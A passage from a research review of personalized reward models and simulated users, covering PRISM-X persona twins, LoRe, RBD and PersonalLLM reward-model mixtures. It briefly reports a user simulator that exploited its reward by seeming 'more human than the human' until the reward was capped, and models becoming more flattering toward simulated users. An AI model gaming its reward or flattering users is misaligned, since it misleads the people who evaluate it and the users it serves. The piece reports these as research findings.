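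Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty on personal weights to check whether it had suppressed a real signal, but this didn't help. The personal parts also didn't help for the 141 Community Alignment annotators with at least 200 pairs, or for the 37 with at least 250.

They also tested the method on 60 new annotators from the same dataset, keeping the basis and shared weights fixed and learning only a deviation for each annotator.

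| Choices from each new annotator | Shared weights only | After adding the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting to individual annotators never improved on the shared weights. The shared weights predicted newcomers' choices 2.9 points better than the original reward model, so RBD had learned something about annotators in general from the human data.

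### Planting a preference in PRISM

RBD might have missed individual preferences in PRISM only because the dataset contains few choices per person. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by giving two groups of users opposite preferences along one direction in PRISM's embedding space. For each real pair of responses, they removed any existing difference along that direction and added one of known size. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy was 54% without an added difference and 83% with one. For an added difference of that size, accuracy was 88% with a user's own weights and 57% with a single set of weights for everybody.

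PRISM therefore has enough data to reveal a preference of this kind, but the planted preference was very strong. The added difference was half as long as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction normally accounts for about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of that length, so the planted difference was roughly 32 times what would normally be found along such a direction. The researchers also tried a difference eight times larger, but nothing smaller. There were also only two tastes to find, whereas real people may have many weak ones.

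The synthetic users were easy to learn from in other ways. They made no mistakes in their choices, the experimenters left out pairs that a user scored about equally, and the users had almost no tastes in common. Real annotators seem to share strong tastes and have much weaker individual ones. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their controls don't rule out weaker preferences, or preferences that the embeddings encode differently.

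### Why the signal might be missing

People may have stable individual preferences that are too weak to matter much for prediction. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for the response features on which Community Alignment annotators differ most. Annotators differed by far the most on format, with an estimated 18% preferring paragraphs to bulleted lists.

Suppose the other 82% prefer lists, and everyone picks their preferred format in 60% of the pairs that differ in format. A shared model that always predicts lists is right on 0.82 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.4 = 56.4% of those pairs. A personal model predicts whichever format the user has chosen more often so far.

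| Past choices about format | Accuracy on new pairs that differ in format |
|---|---|
| None (lists for everybody) | 56.4% |
| 5 | 53.7% |
| 13 | 55.4% |
| 25 | 56.9% |
| Unlimited | 60.0% |

Every annotator in this example has a lasting preference, but personalizing to it makes predictions worse until the annotator has made about 20 relevant choices. If one pair in ten differs in format, reaching 20 takes about 200 judged pairs. Even unlimited data would raise accuracy over all pairs by only 0.36 points. A cautious method would avoid most of the early loss by staying close to the shared prediction until there is good evidence about the user.

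Noise makes weak preferences harder to find, but it probably doesn't explain all the prediction errors. If Community Alignment annotators repeat their choices as often as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, the highest observable accuracy would be about 80%. RBD's shared weights reach 67%. Part of that 13-point gap could be individual taste, and part could be common tastes that the model failed to learn.

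Preferences may also depend on the prompt. Ana may want brief answers to factual questions and long answers to questions about grief, while Ben wants the reverse. RBD gives each person one set of weights for every prompt, so it can represent this pattern only if the embeddings happen to encode brevity differently for the two kinds of question. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced most disagreements between annotators to factors such as vague tasks and response style, not simple noise. When a task is vague, two people may choose differently because they interpreted it differently, and those interpretations may not carry over to the next prompt.

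Another possibility is that the embeddings leave out what people disagree about. They come from a single reward model trained to predict which response people in general prefer, and that training may not have required it to represent the difference between a spiritual and a secular reply. The planted preference can't test this explanation, because the researchers put it directly into the embeddings. They could repeat the experiment with embeddings from several other models, including some not trained on preferences.

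A few hundred pairs per person may also be too few to learn individual preferences. The results for annotators with over 200 pairs are some evidence against this, but TL;DR would allow a much stronger test, because its 40 most active workers labeled several thousand pairs each. Personalization experiments on TL;DR have typically trained on only 100 or 150 pairs per worker, to imitate services with little feedback. Training on all of them would show whether individual preferences can be learned when data is plentiful, at least for workers who learned a common standard.

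### Studies that report gains

Other studies report larger gains on real people. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to infer a persona from each person's choices. The model guesses why the person preferred one response to another, and the method keeps the guesses that help predict the person's other choices. The model then writes a persona from these guesses. Much like a persona-prompted user, a language model judge receives the persona and some of the person's past choices in its prompt and predicts the next choice.

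The largest judge, Llama 70B, improved from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. The PRISM result came from the past choices alone, without a persona. People had a median of only 7 pairs on Chatbot Arena and 22 on PRISM, including test pairs.

But the judge without this information was given nothing else about either dataset. A few past choices show what Ana likes, but also what Chatbot Arena users in general tend to like. When Ryan and colleagues trained a single shared reward model on each dataset, it scored 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, well above every personalized judge. Adding personas to its training and test prompts changed these figures to 72.2% and 64.0%, well within the margins of error. With smaller models, personas sometimes lowered accuracy.

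The researchers also selected the test pairs in a way that put the ordinary judge at a disadvantage. They kept prompts that seemed suitable for personalization, and pairs on which five language model judges strongly disagreed. This is a sensible way to find matters of taste, but it removes the pairs that are easy for an ordinary judge, so the same prompts would probably bring a smaller gain across all of a person's choices.

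The personas seem to contain some individual information. GPT-4o-mini checked whether each PRISM persona matched its owner's written statement of what an AI should do. Personas written by Llama 70B matched their owner's statement 56% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for a randomly chosen participant's statement. Shared topics could explain some of this difference, as in the news experiment, because a person who talks about religion may also mention it in their statement.

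*One Adapts to Any* (2026) compares several personalization methods with a stricter baseline, a shared reward model trained on the same human choices. On PRISM, the shared model scored 64.4%, and GPO, VPL, PAL, LoRe and both versions of SynthesizeMe scored between 61.5% and 64.4%. The paper's own method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns starting weights for all users and then adjusts them slightly for each one. It scored 64.9% with the same embeddings as most of the other methods. On TL;DR with 100 training pairs per worker, it scored 68.8% and the shared model scored 67.8%.

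The half-point and one-point gains are averages over 20 random splits of the users, so they are probably real. But some of the improvement may come from the new way the method trains the shared starting weights, rather than from learning individual preferences. Scoring everyone with the unadjusted starting weights would show how much the personal adjustment contributes, as setting δᵤ to zero does in RBD.

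| | Data | Pairs per user | Baseline | Accuracy without and with the personal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Median 7 | Judge not trained on the dataset | 56.7%, 62.0% |
| Ryan and colleagues | PRISM | Median 22 | Judge not trained on the dataset | 54.4%, 57.8% |
| Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Median 7 | Shared model trained on the dataset | 71.5%, 72.2% |
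| Ryan and colleagues | PRISM | Median 22 | Shared model trained on the dataset | 63.5%, 64.0% |
| *One Adapts to Any* | PRISM | About 3 conversations for training | Shared model trained on the dataset | 64.4%, 64.9% |
| *One Adapts to Any* | TL;DR | 100 for training | Shared model trained on the dataset | 67.8%, 68.8% |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment | Median 225 | Same model without δᵤ | 67%, 67% |

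The large gains all come from comparisons with a model that had not learned the population's preferences. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports another such comparison, in which Meta Reward Modeling scored 69.1% on a PRISM test and a ready-made reward model scored 64.7%. In *One Adapts to Any*, training a shared model on PRISM without any personalization added 4.9 points to a ready-made reward model's accuracy, which would be enough to account for the whole 4.4-point difference.

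The best evidence for an individual signal in Community Alignment comes from Movva and colleagues, who personalized only the preference for paragraphs or lists. They trained a shared model on the less active half of the annotators, then learned one number for each more active annotator from up to 16 of that person's conversations, or roughly 40 comparisons. Personalization raised AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by up to 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain.

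This is compatible with the null result from RBD, which had to estimate eight numbers per person with no advance information about which preferences divide people. But the baseline leaves some doubt, because if the more active annotators as a group feel differently about lists than other annotators do, learning a number for each of them would help even if they all agreed with one another. Using a shared model trained on other active annotators as the baseline would resolve this.

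People also differ reliably in ways that don't affect which response they choose. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusted a shared reward model's predictions to the way each PRISM participant used the 100-point rating scale. This reduced the typical error in predicting ratings by 8.6%, mostly by learning that some people rate everything higher than others do. If someone adds ten points to every rating, the order of the responses doesn't change, so accuracy at predicting which of two responses a person rated higher stayed at 68.3%. A study that measures only rating error could therefore report successful personalization even though the method can't choose a better response for anyone.

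None of these studies tests whether people prefer the answers that a personalized model writes. Testing this requires experiments like those in PRISM-X, where Kirk and colleagues studied personalized fine-tuning with both real and simulated users.

### Benchmarks with built-in room for improvement

Some benchmarks are built to ensure that there are individual preferences to learn. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from real users' questions and lists of what each user wanted from the answer. A language model wrote one answer that covered the list and another that deliberately avoided it. On a five-point scale, human raters gave the first kind at least 4.8 for meeting the user's wishes and the second kind about 1.5. Even the best reward model tested chose correctly no more than 76% of the time. It could reach that accuracy without seeing anything about the user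 partly because some of what one user wants is what most people want.

PersonalLLM guarantees room for improvement through the weights it uses to mix reward models into simulated users. On these mixtures, the shared reward model in Bose and colleagues' experiments left 7 to 14 points to gain. On real people, the shared models compared above leave about 28 to 37 points, but personalization has so far recovered about one of them. A method that gains ten points on PersonalLLM has shown that it can find strong, stable preferences where they exist. But the size of that gain depends on how different the experimenter made the simulated users, so it can't be used to estimate how much the method would help people.

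The ranking of methods could also change. Adapting to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Community Alignment, but a benchmark in which everyone has a strong individual preference can't penalize a method for inferring differences that don't exist.

An experimenter could correct this by moving each simulated user's weights toward the population average:

wᵢ′ = (1 − λ) × w_average + λ × wᵢ

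The users are those of PersonalLLM at λ = 1 and identical at λ = 0. The expected squared difference between two users is proportional to λ², so at α = 0.05, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 reduces it from 1.2 to 0.3. At λ = 0 there is nothing individual to learn, and a sound method should do no worse than the shared model. Small values of λ, where personalization adds about one point, would come closest to what researchers have measured on people.

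## How do persona-prompted users compare with the people they imitate?

A persona-prompted user may differ from the person it imitates because the description leaves out something important about that person, or because the language model fails to follow the description. Most tests check only for the second problem, because their personas don't describe specific people. PRISM-X paired each simulated user with a real person, so it could check for both problems together.

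### From a sketch to a profile

The simplest persona is a demographic sketch, such as "Ana is 45, teaches in a primary school and lives in Texas." A richer one adds her personality and habits, her own account of what she wants from an AI, or her past choices. Among the simulators that Zhao and colleagues used as baselines, one looks up the user's relevant past interactions and puts them in the prompt, and another has the model describe itself in the first person as the user before it answers.

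For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 fictional Americans. They sampled attributes such as age, income and occupation from individual records in the American Community Survey, and GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the combinations as inconsistent. They drew personality scores from the statistics of a standard questionnaire, picked quirks and mannerisms from a list, and had GPT-4 write the open-ended parts. The personas include a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who gardens and talks with her hands, and a ten-year-old who hums while concentrating.

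Each persona comes with 200 pairs of answers to questions from PRISM. GPT-4 first answered each question without seeing the persona, then rewrote the answer to suit it, and the dataset records the rewritten answer as the preferred one. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time. But for every persona, GPT-4 was told that the persona likes short answers and that the rewrite must be shorter than the original. If GPT-4 usually complied, a reward model shared by all users could identify the preferred answer by length alone.

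Castricato and colleagues also compared the simulated users with people. They showed 20 personas to 80 participants, who chose the answers they thought each persona would prefer. GPT-4's agreement with the majority of participants, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. So GPT-4's guesses about a persona's preferences are similar to people's guesses. But the participants were also imitating strangers, perhaps with the same stereotypes, and the study did not ask people who fit the personas, such as a retired manager from the Philippines, which answers they preferred.

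Current models are good at acting on a persona. *AgentPersonaBench*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), hides one trait among hundreds in a synthetic profile and then sets an everyday task, such as having a vegan persona order dinner without mentioning veganism. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of 2,460 tasks. But many models can still be persuaded to act out of character. The median model passed 81% of food tasks on a questionnaire but only 49% in a chat where the other party suggested something out of character. These scores measure how faithfully a model follows an invented profile, which is necessary but far from sufficient for imitating a real person.

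### What 530 people preferred

The 530 PRISM participants who returned for PRISM-X in 2025 each compared four language models. One was the base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of it on everybody's pooled PRISM choices, and another with a small learned vector for each participant. The fourth model's prompt described the participant, using either a demographic sketch or GPT-4o's summary of their PRISM data. Some participants got the 8-billion-parameter Llama for this fourth model, and others got the 70-billion-parameter one.

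Each participant did four trials: one on any subject, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they wrote an opening message, saw answers from all four models side by side and picked a favorite. They talked to the four for at least two minutes, then ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said what they would pay for each. The models had labels such as "Model A", in a random order that changed between trials.

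| | Favorite after one answer | Rating compared with the base model | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 characters |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 characters |
| Base model | 22.0% | 0 | 306 characters |
| Personalized prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |

Fine-tuning on people's choices clearly helped, but personalizing it added little. Ratings of the personalized and non-personalized fine-tuned models differed by 1.5 points out of 100, and the difference in their final rankings could have been due to chance. Participants would have paid 10 cents a week more for the personalized model. These results, from people judging new answers written for them, fit the weak individual signal that researchers have found in stored choices.

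Length explains part of the result. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being the favorite by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, personalized fine-tuning kept a significant advantage over the base model, the advantage of pooled fine-tuning shrank more, and the penalty for prompting disappeared from the choices and rankings. They also warn that prompting probably works better with stronger models and more carefully designed prompts.

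### A twin for each participant

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with persona-prompted users. They gave each participant a twin by prompting GPT-4o with that person's demographics, self-description and statement of how an AI should behave. Judging twins read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. Conversing twins received only the subject of the trial, held their own conversations with all four models and then ranked them. The second task is closer to how researchers use simulated users, since a new method has no human conversations to read.

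To compare overall results, the researchers fitted a Plackett–Luce model to each set of rankings. It extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer lists and gives each language model a positive strength. A language model's chance of being ranked first is its strength divided by the sum of all four strengths. The same rule applies to second place among the remaining three, and so on. The strengths estimated from the judging twins' rankings correlated at 0.99 with those from people's rankings, and those from the conversing twins' rankings correlated at 0.98. The conversing twins reproduced the human order of the four models, while the judging twins put pooled fine-tuning ahead of personalized fine-tuning.

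The twins were much less accurate on single trials. The table compares that accuracy with how well people's own ratings matched their rankings in the same trial. Two rows are estimates calculated from how often people ranked each model first.

| Prediction of one person's ranking | Average τ | Pairs in the right order | Favorite correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| A random other person's ranking (estimate) | About 0.05 | 53% | 27% |
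| The overall human order, for everybody (estimate) | About 0.2 | 60% | 33% |
| Conversing twin | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Judging twin | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

A conversing twin was therefore no better at naming its person's favorite than always guessing personalized fine-tuning. That guess relies on knowing the human result in advance, but it uses no information about the individual. Judging twins did better on favorites, though some of that may come from the conversations they read rather than the profile, since any competent judge could see when a model gave a poor answer in a particular trial. Running the judging twins again without a profile would show how much the profile contributes.

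Conversing twins were also at a disadvantage because they judged different conversations from the ones their humans had. To reduce this difference, Kirk and colleagues gave a third set of twins the person's opening message. The average τ stayed at about 0.1, so sharing the first message was evidently not enough to make a twin judge like its person. The correlation of strengths fell to 0.95 because these twins reversed the order of the base model and prompting.

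### Why the averages match

Simulated twins can be wrong about most individuals and right about the population, because many of the errors cancel out. The simulator that assigned tastes at random reproduced a 60–40 split but matched the tastes of only 52 people in 100. Such twins would still produce estimates of model strength that correlate perfectly with those from real people.

A single simulator can also have a stable overall score while its results on individual tasks vary. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol three times on the same 565 chat tasks. Its overall pass rate had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points between runs, but agreement on which tasks it passed was moderate (kappa of 0.46).

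Adding more simulated users doesn't correct errors that all lean the same way. In PRISM-X, people were more likely to rank a model first if it behaved like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. Each extra point on a ten-point scale of this behavior multiplied the odds by 1.12, with length and other traits held constant. For conversing twins, it multiplied the odds by about 0.96. Three extra points would therefore multiply a model's odds of being ranked first by 1.4 with people but by less than 0.9 with the twins.

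Errors also cancel out less well when testing personalization than when testing general quality, because a method that learns that Ana likes spiritual replies scores no better if her twin has Ben's tastes. This could be why the judging twins ranked the two fine-tuned models in the opposite order from people, in the one comparison that depended on individual fit. But the conversing twins matched people's order despite predicting individuals less accurately, and people barely distinguished the two models, so both results may be due to chance.

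The high correlations are also weak evidence because they rest on only four models. If the two sets of strengths were unrelated, a correlation of 0.98 or more would turn up only roughly one time in a hundred, but the main problem is that very crude rules also do well. The average length of each model's first answer has a correlation of 0.97 with the percentage of people who chose it, so a simulated user that only counted characters would have looked almost as valid as GPT-4o. The twins and people did give length similar weight. An experiment with models that differ in substance but write answers of equal length would be a much harder test.

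### Position, topics and tone

The twins were most biased by the order of the conversations in their prompt. The order was random, so each position should have held the favorite 25% of the time.

| | First | Last |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Judging twins | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Conversing twins | 44.9% | 7.2% |

Randomizing the order of the conversations keeps order effects from favoring any one model overall, but it doesn't correct individual judgements. If a twin's verdict depends mostly on which conversation came first, it carries little information about the person. An experimenter could have each twin judge the same four conversations several times in different orders and average the rankings, though this would require several times as many judgements.

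In conversation, the twins also chose different subjects than the people they imitated, favoring familiar debates about universal basic income, remote work and work-life balance. Only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to the UK or news from after GPT-4o's training. Safety training may teach a model not to raise the first three, and a persona prompt could supply the news only if the experimenter included it.

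The twins resembled one another far more than the people they imitated did. Kirk and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between messages from every pair of users, and the distributions for humans and twins hardly overlapped. The gap was largest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where people varied most but the twins remained similar. Testing a personalization method on the twins therefore removes much of the variation between users that the method is meant to handle.

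GPT-5.4 scored both sides' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Conversing twins |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive agreement and praise | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Treating the AI as a friend | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating phrases from the profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.3 | 2.3 |

These differences arose even though the prompt had told the twins to be casual and to write no more than 50 words. They also made the models under test more opinionated, more specific and more flattering with twins than with people. A researcher who tests a method on such users is partly judging answers that the method wouldn't give to a real person.

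Users and models also influenced each other differently when the users were twins. Kirk and colleagues took conversations with at least three user messages and predicted each side's agreeableness from the other side's previous turn. With people, a one-point rise in the user's score predicted a 0.15-point rise in the model's next turn, and a one-point rise in the model's score predicted a 0.06-point rise in the user's, so flattery tended to build up slowly. With twins, the model's influence on the user was the same, but a one-point rise in the user's score predicted a 0.08-point fall in the model's. Friendliness showed a similar reversal, and the twins' friendliness depended mainly on how friendly they had already been, with no clear response to the model.

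These correlations over successive turns do not prove causation. But they suggest that testing with such twins could miss a model that becomes steadily more flattering in long conversations with people, because the model tends to become less flattering with twins.

### Simulators trained on people

Kirk and colleagues describe the design they tested, a persona prompt for GPT-4o, as common but fairly naive, and say their results don't limit what better simulators can do. Several newer simulators learn from real users' behavior. *HumanLM* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to predict a user's state of mind before generating that user's reply.

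In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on PRISM conversations. The model sees a user's earlier messages, a persona that another model has inferred from them, and the current conversation, and it writes the next message. A judge compares this with what the person really wrote and gives a score s from 1 (the real message is clearly the human one) to 7 (the generated message is). The reward is

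(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 removes any benefit from seeming more human than the human, which the model had learned to exploit in early experiments.

When participants saw a PRISM user's history and two possible messages, they mistook the new model's message for the real one 57% of the time. The figure was 49% for a version trained only to imitate real messages, and 50% for the new model on Reddit discussions. But the generated messages usually differed in content from what the person had said. A model judge scored the similarity of one version's PRISM messages at only about 5 out of 100. Wang and colleagues argue that a good simulator needn't reproduce the one message on record, because a person could say many things in the same situation. That is reasonable for generating realistic conversations, but less so for predicting what Ana will ask or choose.

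A simulator that judges pick as the human more than half the time may still be easy to distinguish from real people. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) discuss an earlier experiment in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. They argue that these judges could tell the two apart rather well but attached the wrong labels. A simulator can get picked by always producing the most typically human message, whereas real people often write untypical ones. They propose comparing whole collections of messages, so that a lack of variety counts against the simulator.

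Kang and colleagues attribute many of the twins' faults to the training that turns a language model into an assistant. They compared assistants with their base models, which have only learned to continue text. In a travel-planning task, people expressed an average of 0.9 assigned preferences per message, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and assistants 2.8 to 6.6. When asked how they were doing, a person and a base model said they were fine, but an assistant requested outdoor seating. The twins in PRISM-X similarly repeated their profiles.

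Base models have their own weaknesses, such as going off topic and losing track of the user's goals. One remedy is a tandem, in which a base model writes several candidate messages and an assistant selects one without editing it. On three collections of real messages, the tandem kept nearly all of the base models' realism and most of their variety.

These improvements all concern what simulated users write. None of the three projects tested whether the simulator ranks an assistant's answers as the person would, so a simulated user that writes perfectly natural messages might still judge answers no better than the GPT-4o twins. Researchers could test this fairly easily, because Kirk and colleagues released the human conversations and rankings, which are all the judging task requires.

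### Judges that see personalization everywhere

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, by Zhang, Liu and August (2026), tests a setup closely related to persona prompting. Its model judges receive facts about a person and decide what that person's assistant should do, but they don't play the person. The facts came from real conversations with chatbots, and three human annotators and five language models judged the same material.

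The first difficulty was inferring users' attributes accurately. When a language model listed each user's attributes, annotators doubted or rejected more of those drawn from real conversations than from synthetic ones. Over half of the doubtful attributes were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone is learning French. Anyone who builds a persona from a person's chat history will have the same problem.

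The judges then decided which attributes should affect the answer to a new prompt. Each annotator marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the language models marked 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.60) more than the annotators did (0.43), but they agreed much less with the annotators (0.30). One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about music theory. Agreement among several model judges is therefore poor evidence that they agree with people.

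Finally, the five models wrote answers using only the attributes that most annotators had judged relevant, and both the annotators and the model judges compared these with generic answers. On a scale where 3 means no preference, the annotators' average was 3.18, and they found 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. The model judges' averages ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. Several of them gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned an attribute ("given your interest in…"), but such mentions made little difference to the annotators' scores.

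The model judges' ratings correlated with the annotators' average at only 0.11 to 0.38, but the annotators correlated with one another at just 0.33. A fourth annotator about as consistent as these three would have correlated with their average at roughly 0.44, so the best model judges weren't far behind. The model judges' inflated ratings are the clearer fault, because they would lead a researcher to conclude that personalization helps when people see little benefit.

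The annotators were also rating answers meant for someone else. Ana might welcome a reference to her job that seems forced to them. PRISM-X is stronger evidence on this point because every participant judged answers intended for them.

### What carries over to reward model mixtures

Neither study tested a reward model mixture, but its design rules out some of these failures. A mixture can't favor an answer because it comes first, and it has no profile to repeat or list of attributes to overuse. It also writes no messages, which avoids narrow topics and flattery of the model under test. However, this means it can't show how a model and a user affect each other over a conversation. If an experimenter adds a language model to write the user's messages, the problems of tone and topic return, even though the mixture still judges the answers.

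Nobody can calculate a τ between one of PersonalLLM's simulated users and the person it represents, because each simulated user is a mixture of reward models and there is no such person. The mixtures can only be compared with people at the population level. In PRISM-X, population-level comparisons looked excellent even though the predictions for individuals were poor. A mixture that ranked four models correctly should therefore be treated with the same caution as the twins.

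Simulated users built from reward models can also inherit shared biases, since reward models, like the twins, can favor length or a particular style. They can also lack a preference that real people share. PersonalLLM's simulated users had no common preference about length, while people in PRISM-X strongly favored longer first answers. PRISM-X's answers were only about 300 characters long, and people may stop wanting longer answers at several times that length. But if the difference is real, a mixture of reward models could fail to reproduce even the overall order that GPT-4o's twins recovered.

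Zhang, Liu and August report the only direct result on reward models. They trained several small ones on their annotators' ratings of personalized answers, and the models' scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.3, similar to the better model judges. The reward models in a mixture were not trained on such ratings and are given no information about the user, so there is little reason to expect them to be better at identifying answers that suit a particular person.

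## Which methods does a reward model mixture favour by design?

A method can do well on PersonalLLM because it models people well, or because it suits the way Zollo and colleagues built their simulated users. Their reward model mixtures favor methods that treat each user as a weighted sum of rewards, and may help methods that rely on a reward model similar to those in the mixtures. When a method generates new answers, the mixtures also favor anything that raises reward model scores, whether or not people would like it.

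### One formula for users and method

LoRe, the low-rank method of Bose and colleagues, predicts user i's score for response y to prompt x as

pᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ · R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢₖ · Rₖ(x, y)

PersonalLLM generates the user's actual score as

Rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ · RM₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ₁₀ · RM₁₀(x, y)

In both formulas, the weights are never negative and add up to 1. PersonalLLM starts from ten existing reward models, while LoRe learns its k basis rewards from users' choices. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 basis rewards and kept the number that worked best on validation data, so LoRe could have about one basis reward for each of PersonalLLM's reward models.

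LoRe may not fit the simulated users exactly. It computes each basis reward as a linear function of a frozen reward model's embedding of the prompt and response, and the ten reward models' scores may not be linear functions of that embedding.

Competing methods match the mixture less closely. VPL feeds a hidden vector for each user into a neural network, which has to learn the weighted addition of tastes from data. PAL scores a response by its distance from the user's ideal point. Bose and colleagues note that one version of PAL is a special case of LoRe's formula, but their parameter counts suggest that they tested the other version. By the same counts, VPL learns about 2.4 million parameters, while LoRe learns about 51,000 with ten basis rewards and 1,000 users. The experiment supplied only 45 choices from each of those users, which gives a small model of the right form a clear advantage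 over a large, flexible one.

### Users who don't fit

Real users may not follow the formula. Suppose one basis reward measures detail and another measures warmth. Two replies are equally warm, but the long one scores 2 for detail and the brief one 0. The long reply's total is then higher by twice the user's weight on detail.

| | Factual questions | Questions about grief | Weight on detail that fits |
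|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Wants the long reply | Wants the long reply | Any positive weight |
| Ben | Wants the brief reply | Wants the brief reply | Only a negative weight |
| Ana | Wants the brief reply | Wants the long reply | None |

With these two basis rewards, the best LoRe can do for Ben is a weight of zero, which makes the replies tie. But LoRe can learn a third basis reward that favors brevity and put Ben's weight on it. In general, one extra basis reward is enough to make up for the ban on negative weights, because it can point opposite to the sum of the others.

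Eldagla and colleagues compared LoRe with RBD, which allows negative weights, on their synthetic users, who often like what others dislike. With one basis reward, LoRe predicted 51% of choices and RBD predicted 89%. With two, LoRe also reached 89%.

Ana is harder for LoRe to represent. Like RBD, LoRe needs embeddings that distinguish the two kinds of question, but it also needs enough users with the same pattern of preferences to learn a basis reward for it. If people's preferred length varied independently across ten kinds of question, LoRe would need about ten basis rewards for length alone. Testing on PersonalLLM can't reveal this weakness, because each simulated user applies the same weights to every prompt.

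Comparing LoRe's lead on PersonalLLM with its lead on people might show how much the shared formula helps, but a fault in LoRe's published code complicates this. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could spot the rejected response by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than a ready-made reward model's. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the fault had inflated the published accuracies. It isn't clear whether the fault also affected the PersonalLLM results.

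### The inverse crime

Researchers who infer hidden properties from measurements, such as an object's shape from the waves it scatters, call this kind of test an inverse crime. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) traces the name to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who used it for generating and interpreting artificial data with the same model. They warned that success in such a test is trivial, and wanted the program that generates the data to have no connection to the one that interprets it.

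Changing minor settings is not enough to avoid the problem. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) recommends changing the simulation's noise, surface, light scattering and resolution. It cautions that even then, simulations will probably give better results than real observations, which contain more kinds of variation and error. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe at three values of α, but this changed only how concentrated the weights were, not the formula. LoRe's lead in all three populations therefore doesn't show that it would also lead on users simulated with a different formula.

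Research on treatment effects shows how much the choice of formula can matter. Methods in this field estimate how much a treatment would help each person, but nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, so researchers often take real people's characteristics and invent both outcomes with a formula. One such benchmark in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021) used records of 747 premature infants. On that benchmark, TARNet, a neural network that predicts both outcomes and subtracts one from the other, easily beat Causal Forest, which estimates the difference directly.

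The benchmark's formula made the two outcomes very different, so their difference was complicated and hard to estimate directly. Curth and van der Schaar kept the same infants and treatments but changed the formula to make the difference simple. Almost all the relative results reversed, and Causal Forest became the best method throughout.

*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) also found that method rankings in that field did not carry over from 112 benchmarks with simulated outcomes to five with real ones, even with the same measures of success. The closest comparison used advertising data on nearly 14 million people, with the same characteristics and treatments in the simulated and real versions. Methods built on XGBoost, a standard tool for tables of data, did well in both versions, but a different one came first in each. This case study covered only six methods and scored the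 two versions with different measures. Real data also don't show each person's true treatment effect, so the ranking on real outcomes is uncertain too.

### Judges and methods with common parts

A method may also benefit if its embeddings come from a reward model similar to those that judge it. Bose and colleagues took their embeddings from a Skywork reward model. It was probably Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which Eldagla and colleagues used and whose embeddings have the same length. That model isn't one of PersonalLLM's ten judges, but two of the judges also come from the Llama family. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 is built on the closely related Llama 3, and beaver-7b-v1.0-cost on the original LLaMA.

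Reward models built on the same base model can share value biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favored words about love and friendship. This difference appeared even between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. For a prompt requesting the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version "Love". Earlier work cited in the paper compared how ten reward models ranked words, and attributed 27% of the variance in their differences to the choice between Llama and Gemma.

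Embeddings from a Llama-based model may therefore make a Llama-based judge easier to predict. Only two of the ten judges are Llama-based, so the effect on Bose and colleagues' results may be small. Training data could also overlap, but Zollo and colleagues list their reward models without the data used to train them, so someone would have to check each model separately.
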